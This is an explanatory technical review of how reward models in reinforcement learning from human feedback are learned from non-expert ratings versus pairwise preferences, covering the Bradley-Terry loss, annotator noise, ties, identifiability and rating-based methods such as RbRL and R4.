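# Ratings and Pairwise Preferences from Non-Expert Annotators in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

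## The two kinds of feedback and how they are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is computed by a formula that an engineer supplies. In RLHF, a second program estimates the reward from human judgements instead. A person can give a rating by scoring one sample of behaviour at a time, or a pairwise preference by saying which of two samples is better. Both take up the time of annotators, who often know little about the task, so it matters which produces a better reward estimate for the same amount of their time.

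### The training loop

Researchers call the learning program the agent. It acts in an environment, for instance a video game or the simulated body of a robot, one step at a time. At each step it receives a description of the current state and chooses an action; the rule by which it chooses is its policy. The environment answers each action with a number, the reward. The sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour is the return, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return. A complete run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. Many papers discount later rewards, so that the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is

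$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Writing the reward formula is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and if it only roughly captures the task, the agent will often satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg properly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which describes the same work for general readers, uses the example of a backflip, which few people could define in a formula although anyone can judge one. A person could in principle reward the agent directly at each step, but such agents need hundreds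 or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone can watch.

The solution of Christiano and colleagues is to have people judge a small sample of the behaviour and to train a reward model on their judgements. The reward model is a neural network that predicts the reward for any state and action, including the great majority that no person ever sees. Three processes run side by side:

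1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts short segments out of the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one or two seconds. The person judges them.
3. The reward model trains on all the judgements collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the agent.

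In online feedback, annotators judge clips of the agent's behaviour while it is learning. The agent acts at random at first and improves later, so annotators see different material from one hour to the next. In offline feedback, annotators judge a fixed collection of clips once, and the reward model trains on their judgments before the agent begins to learn. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) test a rating method both ways in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*.

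Ratings and preferences use the same loop, but they differ in the question the annotator answers in process 2 and in how the reward model fits the answers in process 3. The usual fitting rule for preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one clip to the other.

### One clip or two

The Half Cheetah is a standard test robot. The *Half Cheetah* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes it as a two-dimensional figure with nine links and eight joints that should run to the right as fast as possible. Suppose an annotator sees two clips of it from early in training. In clip A, the robot has fallen on its back and slides slowly to the right. In clip B, it twitches on the spot.

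A rating is an absolute judgement of one clip on a fixed scale. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu et al., 2023) numbers the steps of the scale, called rating classes, from 0 to $n-1$. The classes might be "bad" and "good" when $n=2$, or run from "very bad" to "very good" when $n=5$. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. On the two-class scale, our annotator watches clip A and rates it "bad", then watches clip B and rates it "bad" too.

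A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two clips is better. The annotator watches A and B together and picks A, because sliding to the right is at least movement in the correct direction. Christiano and colleagues also offer a "tie" button and a "can't tell" button. The reward model treats a tie as an even split between the two clips, and the system discards pairs the annotator could not judge.

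The preference shows that A beats B, which the two ratings missed. But an annotator who can only choose between clips cannot report, in the words of White and colleagues, that "A is better than B, but they're both bad". A tie does not help, since two bad clips can tie as easily as two excellent ones. An algorithm that learns only from preferences therefore gets no direct information about how far the agent still is from what the person wants, and White and colleagues worry that it may end up with a mediocre policy as a result.

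Two clips from late in training might both show a clean run, with one slightly faster. If the annotator rates both "good", the ratings lose the difference in speed, but a preference for the faster run records it. A finer rating scale would also record it, provided the annotator can tell the steps apart and apply them the same way an hour later.

Preferences also leave out how much better the preferred sample is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with language models. One answer may beat another because it corrects dangerous medical advice or because it has better style, and preference data records a single win in both cases. Ratings can in principle record the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the usual short scales do so, because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5.

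### The dispute over which is better

The main argument for scores is that they can carry more information than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument for crowdsourcing, where many paid strangers answer small questions online. An answer on a scale with 100 values can carry up to 6.6 bits of information, while a choice between two items carries at most one. This advantage depends on the length of the scale, since a two-class rating also carries at most one bit, the same as a preference without ties. Scores can also be sorted to produce comparisons without further annotation. If an annotator rates 100 clips and calls half of them good, those 100 answers put 2,500 pairs of clips in order, though the pairs are far from independent because one mistaken rating spoils about fifty of them.

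Comparisons can reduce the error caused by differences in how people score. Some people score more generously than others, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. When one annotator compares two clips side by side, their general generosity doesn't affect the answer. Many researchers also believe that comparing is easier than rating. Christiano and colleagues chose preferences mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores. Metz and colleagues describe the greater ease of comparison as an assumption behind the format's popularity. White and colleagues question whether comparison is easier when two clips are nearly alike, since the pair can be slow and awkward to compare while each clip may be easy to rate on its own.

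Shah and colleagues observe that the argument depends on how people make comparisons. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that processing data cannot add information, so comparisons that a computer derives from scores cannot contain more information than the scores. But a person comparing two clips may judge them directly instead of scoring each one and subtracting. If direct comparison is a separate mental act with smaller errors, the theorem does not apply to it, and the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on how large the errors in each are, which has to be measured.

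Preferences have largely become the customary form of feedback for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. The prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action, and annotators compare answers to the same prompt. They argue for this format on the grounds that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is surely right, but it is a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations, not to ratings, since rating an answer does not require writing one either. Whitfill and Slocum attribute the avoidance of scores to fears about noise, calibration and mental effort.

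### Who counts as a non-expert

The dispute matters most when the annotators are non-experts, meaning people with no special knowledge of the task, the environment or the learning algorithm. These annotators have usually had some instruction. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors "unfamiliar with the environments and with our algorithm" but gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, such as that the Half Cheetah robot should move to the right as fast as possible. They also asked the contractors to play each video game for five minutes before judging it. White and colleagues recruited participants with no prior knowledge of the simulated robots and first showed them sample videos of good and bad behaviour.

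Researchers sometimes supply the judgements themselves. In the 2017 paper, one author did so for the Half Cheetah because of a lack of time, and in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one author did so for a set of comparison runs. Researchers know what the algorithm needs, so these runs are weak evidence about other annotators.

### Scoring against a hidden reward

RLHF is meant for tasks without a reward formula, but most experiments on it use tasks that have one so that researchers can measure how well the agent performs. This built-in formula is called the environment reward. Researchers hide it from the agent, train the agent on human judgements alone, and then use the formula to score the agent's behaviour. If the annotators' judgements follow the environment reward, an agent that has learned well from them should earn a high return under it.

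To hide the reward, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in video games. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because an early ending is a hint about what the task requires.

The formula can also generate artificial feedback. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note that real human input makes quick evaluation of algorithms prohibitively expensive. They instead use simulated annotators, programs that compute their answers from the environment reward. An annotator that never errs is unrealistic, so they build in several kinds of irrationality.

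The built-in reward is a reliable answer key only to the extent that it measures what annotators were asked to judge. The Half Cheetah's reward has two parts, which MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* lists with weights of 1.0 for running forward and 0.1 for the control cost, a penalty for effort in the joints. Annotators can see only the running. Christiano and colleagues removed such penalties from their robot tasks for this reason. If an experiment keeps them, annotators are scored as less accurate because of something they cannot see. When White and colleagues asked participants to teach another robot, the Hopper, to do a backflip, they judged the result from videos because the built-in reward could not serve as an answer key.

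### Three measures

The most direct measure is the policy's return. The experimenter trains a policy on the learned reward, runs it for several episodes, adds up the environment reward it collects, and repeats this with different random seeds. The return measures the policy's behaviour, which is what ultimately matters. But it depends on chance and on how well the reinforcement learning algorithm works, as well as on the quality of the reward model, and each repetition requires a full training run.

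One can also examine the reward model directly. Metz and colleagues compute the correlation between learned and environment reward on clips that the model did not train on. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. This is useful because, as Liu and colleagues explain, preferences determine only the differences between rewards, not their level. However, training pushes a policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the test clips may not include anything like that behaviour.

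The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, measures how similarly two reward functions rank a set of trajectories. It can also compare a reward function with a person's own preferences. For every pair of trajectories one checks which of the two has the higher return under each reward function, and then computes

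$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that both functions put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied under one function only. The result ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose four Half Cheetah runs have environment returns of 10, 6, 2 and 1, and the reward model gives them 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Of the six pairs, the reward model puts four in the same order as the returns, reverses one (the second and third runs) and ties one (the second and fourth). The coefficient is $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.55.

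The coefficient depends only on the order of the runs, so, like a preference, it doesn't capture how much better one run is than another. A reward model that ranks every run correctly scores 1 even if its estimates of those differences are badly wrong.

### What counts as the same amount of feedback

A fair comparison gives both methods the same feedback budget, which can be counted in different ways. Kharyal and colleagues count labels, so a rating and a preference each count as one. Under this rule, an annotator watches 100 clips to give 100 ratings but 200 clips to give 100 preferences. If the budget is instead counted in clips watched, 200 clips yield either 200 ratings or 100 preferences.

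The third unit is human time. White and colleagues gave each participant 30 minutes per method and let the number of labels vary. Of the three units, time is closest to what an employer pays for, and it is the only one that reflects how fast people label. But a simulated annotator takes no time to answer, so studies that use simulation have to count labels or segments.

Whether the methods are given equal labels or equal segments can decide which one wins. With equal labels, the preference method learns from twice as much footage. If ratings still win, they would probably win by more with equal segments, because the preference method would then have only half as many labels. But if preferences win with equal labels, they might not win with equal segments.

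## How a reward function is learned from pairwise preferences

The agent needs a numerical reward at every step, but the annotator only says which of two clips they prefer. Christiano and colleagues treat the rewards as hidden quantities that explain the annotator's choices, and search for the rewards that make those choices most likely. Later preference methods keep this approach and mostly change which pairs the annotator sees and how the agent uses the learned rewards.

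### Choosing the pairs

Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random sample of the labelled pairs, drawn with replacement. With 700 labels, for instance, each model gets 700 draws, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The models' predictions tend to be similar where labels are plentiful and to differ where they are sparse. To select the next pairs for labelling, the system samples ten times as many candidates as it needs, computes each model's prediction of the annotator's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

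Suppose the three models predict that the left clip wins with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair of running clips, and 0.5 each for a pair in which the robot lies still. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the system keeps only the running clips, because the models' predictions for them differ, whereas all three predict that the motionless clips are about equally good. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later preference method, instead selects pairs by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5, so the motionless clips would rank at the top.

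The benefit of choosing pairs this way is modest. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than random selection. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no gain over random selection and went back to it. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged Quadruped robot but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. One possible explanation, from Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is that the selected pairs often show behaviour that the agent has stopped producing, so a better reward estimate for that behaviour does little to improve the current policy.

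Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on. The model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### From predicted returns to a loss

The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each step of a clip $\sigma$, and the sum of these is the clip's predicted return, $\hat R(\sigma)$. Christiano and colleagues do not discount within a clip. The Bradley-Terry model then turns two predicted returns into the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1:

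$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

The system stores each answer as a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, which are 1 and 0 if the annotator chose clip 1, and 0 and 1 if the annotator chose clip 2. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these weights and the predictions, summed over all the labelled pairs:

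$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1) \ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

If the model predicts a return of 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the annotator prefers A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the annotator prefers B.

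Each training step changes the network slightly to lower the loss. A label for B raises the predicted rewards along B and lowers those along A. The strength of this adjustment equals the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite answer, so surprising labels change the model more. Here, the strength is 0.73 for a label for B and 0.27 for a label for A. The adjustment is the same at every step of a clip because the annotator has not indicated which moment made the clip better. Separating good moments from bad ones requires many comparisons between clips that contain different mixtures of them.

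Christiano and colleagues guard against overfitting by setting aside some of the labels for validation and penalising large network weights. They adjust the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The formula also assumes that annotators judge a clip by the sum of the rewards inside it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a counterexample from a task in which every step has a reward of −1. Any two clips that are both two steps long have the same return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but they would probably favour the one with the better decisions. A regret model instead assumes that annotators judge a clip by how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a regret model described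 people's actual preferences better than summed reward did. Summed reward still remained the dominant assumption, and PEBBLE and its successors use it.

### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes all but vanish when one clip is much better. With a difference of 6 in predicted return, the annotator should pick the worse clip about once in 400 times. But people press the wrong key or look away, and they do so however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues write the corrected prediction as

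$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

and use it in the loss in place of $\hat P$. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the allowance amounts to an error rate of about 5% on the clearest pairs. That is in line with the mistake rates of 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their runs with human annotators.

The allowance makes little difference to close pairs and a large one to lopsided pairs:

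| Predicted difference in return | Loss from a label for the worse clip | | Pull of that label on the difference | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | without allowance | with allowance | without allowance | with allowance |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

However large the difference, the loss from one label cannot exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. At a difference of 6, the adjustment halves the loss and, more importantly, cuts the label's pull to less than a twentieth, so a single mistaken label hardly disturbs a well-supported prediction. But the formula cannot distinguish a careless annotator from a mistaken model. If the model is confidently wrong and the annotator is right, the correct label has the same weak pull, and it takes many such labels to change the prediction.

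Lee and colleagues tested what they took to be the same correction in their B-Pref benchmark, using a simulated annotator that answered wrongly 10% of the time. They saw only marginal gains with 500 labels on the Walker robot and five runs. But they applied the formula to the label instead of the prediction, so that a vote for clip 1 counted as 0.95 for clip 1 and 0.05 for clip 2. At a reward difference of 6, a wrong label then still produces a loss of 5.7 and a gradient of magnitude 0.95, almost the same as without the correction. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the original correction.

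### Ties and pairs the annotator cannot judge

Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same and to save "can't tell" for real confusion. For a tie, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ are both 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the predicted returns are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer. With returns of 3 and 2 the loss is 0.81, and with equal returns it is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Because the loss on a tie cannot fall below this value, a high loss does not always indicate a poor fit. Ibarz and colleagues found high losses in the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are so rare that in many pairs neither clip contains any. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are still informative as long as they are not too common.

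The even split is a workaround, since the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions that add one, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). In the Rao-Kupper model, a clip's predicted return must exceed the other's by a margin $\alpha$ for the clip to have an even chance of winning outright. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and predicted returns of 3 and 2, the better clip wins with probability 0.62, the worse one wins with probability 0.18, and they tie with probability 0.20. When the returns are equal, the probability of a tie rises to 0.24. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning and reports benefits, but it used no preference data in which people had marked the ties.

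B-Pref includes a simulated annotator that answers "equal" when two returns are close, and another that skips a pair when both returns are low. On Quadruped, agents trained with either annotator did better than agents trained with one that always had to choose and always chose correctly. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still follows the same conventions. But when an annotator skips a pair because neither clip shows the desired behaviour, they have in effect rated both clips "bad", and the reward model never receives that rating.

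### Why near-identical pairs give the noisiest labels

The Bradley-Terry model implies that an annotator is more likely to favour the worse of two clips when their true rewards are closer. If the annotator's choices follow the model exactly, this happens 5% of the time when the rewards differ by 3, 27% when they differ by 1 and 48% when they differ by 0.1.

Experiments with people show the same pattern. In *S-EPOA* (2024), annotators compared pairs of clips whose environment returns differed by varying amounts. In one task, they picked the clip in which the Cheetah robot better followed the instruction to run as fast as possible. The smaller the difference in return, the less often their choices matched the environment reward. A labelling experiment in *CLARIFY* (2025) also found that people struggle to tell clips apart when the returns are close.

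This complicates pair selection, because the pairs a reward model is least certain about are often pairs of similar clips. *CLARIFY* therefore favours pairs that are easy to tell apart. In a test on Walker, with three runs of 100 human labels each, people labelled its pairs more accurately. In B-Pref, however, selecting uncertain pairs on Quadruped produced more ties but still led to higher returns. This result may not carry over to people, because the simulated annotator answered "equal" for every close pair, whereas a person might guess. Which pairs give the best estimates also depends on how informative a correct answer to a hard question is.

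A reward model can be useful without fitting preferences between nearly identical clips. In the racing game Enduro, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point, and the simulated annotator of Ibarz and colleagues always picked one as better. The reward model did not learn these distinctions, and its loss stayed at more than four times the minimum. But it did learn that crashes are bad, and its predictions correlated highly with the game score.

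### What preferences leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two returns. If a constant $c$ is added to every clip's return, the difference stays the same:

$$(\hat R(\sigma^1) + c) - (\hat R(\sigma^2) + c) = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)$$

The probability that the first clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do returns of 103 and 102, or −97 and −98. All three pairs fit any set of labels equally well, so it is impossible to learn from preferences alone whether both clips are excellent or both are terrible, however many preferences are collected. This is the mathematical reason for White and colleagues' concern that an agent cannot learn from preferences how much it still has to improve.

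Christiano and colleagues fix the constant by convention, shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also rescale the rewards to a set standard deviation, which is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every episode and leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent can end an episode early, a bonus at every step would reward it for staying alive, and a penalty would reward it for finishing quickly, even by falling over. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings to avoid hints about the task, which also avoids this problem.

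The constant is undetermined partly because both clips in a pair have the same length. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons between clips of any length would determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their proof allows a single step to be compared with an empty clip, whose return is zero, but asking an annotator whether a step is better than nothing amounts to asking for a rating.

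The model can infer the size of a difference in reward only from annotators' mistakes. If people prefer clip A to clip B 73% of the time and clip C to clip D 95% of the time, the model infers a difference of about 1 between A and B and about 3 between C and D. An annotator who never made mistakes would choose A and C every time, which would show only that A ranks above B and C above D. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more fully than perfect ones. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which real annotators' errors are unlikely to follow.

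With a few thousand labels, the same pair rarely comes up twice, so the model has to estimate how often annotators would prefer one clip to the other from similar pairs. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or to one worth 100. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the model needs comparisons with clips in between. The size of the difference between rewards matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. For example, an agent choosing between a guaranteed middling result and an even chance of the best or the worst result cannot decide just from knowing how the three results rank.

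### Training the policy: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA

The learned reward changes whenever new labels arrive, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which learn from the agent's latest behaviour and handle a changing reward well. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and the rest at a declining rate. When they collected all the labels at the start, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys.

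Three later methods reduce the number of labels needed, and studies of ratings use them as baselines:

- **PEBBLE**, by Lee and colleagues, first lets the agent explore without any labels, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that annotators don't have to judge random twitching. It then reuses all of the agent's past experience and recalculates the stored rewards each time the reward model changes.
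- **SURF**, which Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, built on PEBBLE, adds training data without asking the annotator. It fills in the labels of new pairs when the reward model is at least 99% sure of the answer, and it cuts shorter clips out of labelled pairs on the assumption that the preference still holds.
- **QPA**, by Hu and colleagues, asks only about the agent's most recent behaviour and draws half of the policy's training data from it. It also cuts up labelled clips, and it needs only one reward model. It outperformed PEBBLE and SURF on six simulated movement tasks with the same number of labels.

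The evaluations that found these reductions in labeling used simulated annotators that never err. People may find QPA's comparisons harder, since clips from the same recent policy tend to look alike. SURF's confidence threshold filters out uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes, and a reward model trained on wrong labels can make both.

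## How a reward function is learned from ratings

A preference fits directly into the Bradley-Terry model, but a rating needs more interpretation. If an annotator rates a clip "good" on a three-step scale, the reward model receives the number 2, but the scale does not specify how large a return 2 represents. The simplest solution is to treat the number as a measurement of the return. RbRL (White and colleagues) treats each rating class as a range of returns, while R4 (Kharyal and colleagues) uses only the order of the classes.

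### Regression with squared error

Metz and colleagues add up the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of a clip and compare the sum with the rating. For $N$ clips, where $v(\sigma)$ is the rating of clip $\sigma$ and $\hat R(\sigma)$ its predicted return, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\sigma} \big( v(\sigma) - \hat R(\sigma) \big)^2$$

A 50-step clip rated 8 adds nothing to the loss if its predicted rewards average 0.16 per step, because they then sum to 8. If they sum to only 6, the clip adds the squared error, (8 − 6)² = 4. Unlike the preference loss, this loss also determines the absolute level of the reward.

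However, squared error gives large rating mistakes a lot of weight. If an annotator presses 1 for a clip that deserves an 8, and the model correctly predicts 8, the label adds 49 to the sum of squares, and its gradient with respect to the predicted reward is seven times that of a one-step error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient from a single label never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Random errors do less harm when there are many ratings. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state. They assume that each score equals the trajectory's discounted return plus an error that averages zero. With $n$ scored trajectories and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, their bound on the squared error of the learned reward is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2 d / n$. An annotator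 whose errors are twice as large must therefore rate about four times as many trajectories to guarantee the same accuracy.

In tests on random artificial tasks with 100 states, the gap to the best policy shrank towards zero as the number of scored trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. The scores were simulated with a random error of one point and rounded to whole numbers. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) also reports that a reward learned from scores is robust to scoring errors.

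More data does not help if the steps of the rating scale represent unequal differences in return. Suppose an annotator gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3 to runs with returns of 10, 20 and 100. A cautious policy that always earns 20 has an average rating of 2. A riskier policy that earns 100 in 40% of its runs and 10 in the rest has an average rating of only 1.8, although its average return is 46. An agent trained on a reward function that fits the ratings perfectly would choose the cautious policy.

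Researchers who analyse questionnaires have the same difficulty. Liddell and Kruschke warn in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that there is no sure way to detect such distortions while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers. The experiments of Metz and colleagues could not have revealed the distortions either, because their simulated annotator divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, which makes the steps between ratings equal.

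Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models instead. These assume that the annotator has an impression of quality, with some random error, and reports the class it falls into. The model estimates the thresholds between classes from the data, so one class can be much wider than the next. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, with thresholds for graded preferences such as "slightly better" and "much better". El Asri and colleagues also fitted an ordered model to human users' ratings, from 1 to 10, of 1,734 conversations with an appointment-booking system. They used the model's predictions as the scores for their regression.

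### RbRL: classes as bands of return

RbRL also places thresholds between the classes, but it calculates them by counting. Training involves four steps:

1. The reward model predicts the discounted return of every rated clip. RbRL rescales these predictions so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}$$

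2. RbRL sorts the clips by $\tilde R$ and sets class boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$ so that each band contains as many clips as the annotator put in that class.
3. It calculates the probability that the annotator gives the clip rating $i$:

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

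4. It adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy, which for each clip is $-\ln Q_\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the rating the annotator gave.

The product in the exponent of step 3 is negative when the return lies between a class's two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them, so the class whose band contains the return always has the highest probability. When the return is exactly on a boundary, the classes on either side are equally likely. The parameter $k$ represents how reliably the annotator rates, and a higher value means fewer errors.

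Suppose an annotator rates ten clips and calls five "bad", three "neutral" and two "good". The model's rescaled returns, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth clips, at 0.4, and the second lies halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7. For the clip with a return of 0.5, the results are:

| Rating | Band | Exponent, $k=30$ | Probability, $k=30$ | Loss if the annotator gives this rating | Probability, $k=1$ |
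|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | −3.0 | 0.02 | 3.74 | 0.31 |

If the annotator rated this clip "neutral", training hardly changes the prediction. If the rating was "good", training raises the predicted rewards along the clip. RbRL then recalculates the boundaries from the new predictions, so they move too.

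Matching the class sizes accounts for some annotators being stricter than others, but it does not ensure that the model puts the right clips in each class. At the start of training, the model may put five random clips in the "bad" class, and only the cross-entropy loss corrects this.

With two classes and a boundary at $b$, the formula simplifies to

$$Q_\sigma(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - b)}}$$

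This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one clip replaced by a fixed standard. An annotator who rates a clip "good" has in effect preferred it to an imaginary clip on the boundary.

A drawback of the rescaling in step 1 is that adding a constant to every predicted return, or doubling them all, leaves $\tilde R$, and so the loss, unchanged. RbRL therefore leaves the level of the reward undetermined, just as preference learning does. Rating two clips as bad still has an effect, because it places both below the clips with better ratings. But if every clip so far is bad, the best of them still has a rescaled return of 1.

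### Do ratings count as neighbours?

In RbRL, the cross-entropy loss depends on the order of the classes because all the class probabilities come from a single predicted return. With five bands of equal width, $k=30$ and a predicted return in the middle of class 3, the loss is 1.2 higher for a rating of 4 than for a rating of 3, and 4.8 higher for a rating of 1 than for a rating of 3. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that cross-entropy treats each class independently and so ignores that a rating of 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class, but not of RbRL.

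To address this, the researchers add a regression loss to the RbRL loss and let the system learn how much weight to give each. The regression target is the logarithm of $1 + \alpha \sum_t y$, where the sum adds the clip's rating $y$ once for every step. With their value of $\alpha = 0.5$ and a 50-step clip, ratings of 0 to 4 become targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.6. The gap between the targets for ratings 0 and 1 is more than twice as large as the other three gaps together. This replaces equal spacing with a different spacing that the researchers also chose by hand.

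Wu and colleagues compared the combined loss with each of its parts on six tasks, using simulated ratings and ten runs per setting. The combination usually did best, although regression alone was sometimes slightly ahead. Simulated ratings cannot show whether the logarithm matches how people use a rating scale.

### R4: only the order counts

R4 has no class boundaries. It draws one trajectory at random from each rating class, so that the ratings put the sample in a complete order from worst to best. The reward model predicts each trajectory's discounted return, and a sorting procedure converts the $n$ returns into ranks from 0 to $n-1$. The loss is the mean squared difference between each rank $\hat\rho(\tau_i)$ and the annotator's rating $c(\tau_i)$:

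$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big( \hat\rho(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i) \big)^2$$

Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three trajectories rated 1, 2 and 0, which the model ranks 0, 2 and 1. The model places the best trajectory correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or 2/3. If it had swapped the best and worst trajectories, the loss would have been 8/3.

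The network could not learn from ordinary ranks, which are whole numbers that change only when one return overtakes another, so a small change in the reward model almost never changes the loss. R4 therefore uses a differentiable sort, whose "soft" ranks are decimals that shift slightly whenever the returns do. A smoothing parameter balances the accuracy of the ranks against how well they respond to small changes. For each update, R4 repeats the draw 64 times and averages the losses, because a single draw depends too much on chance.

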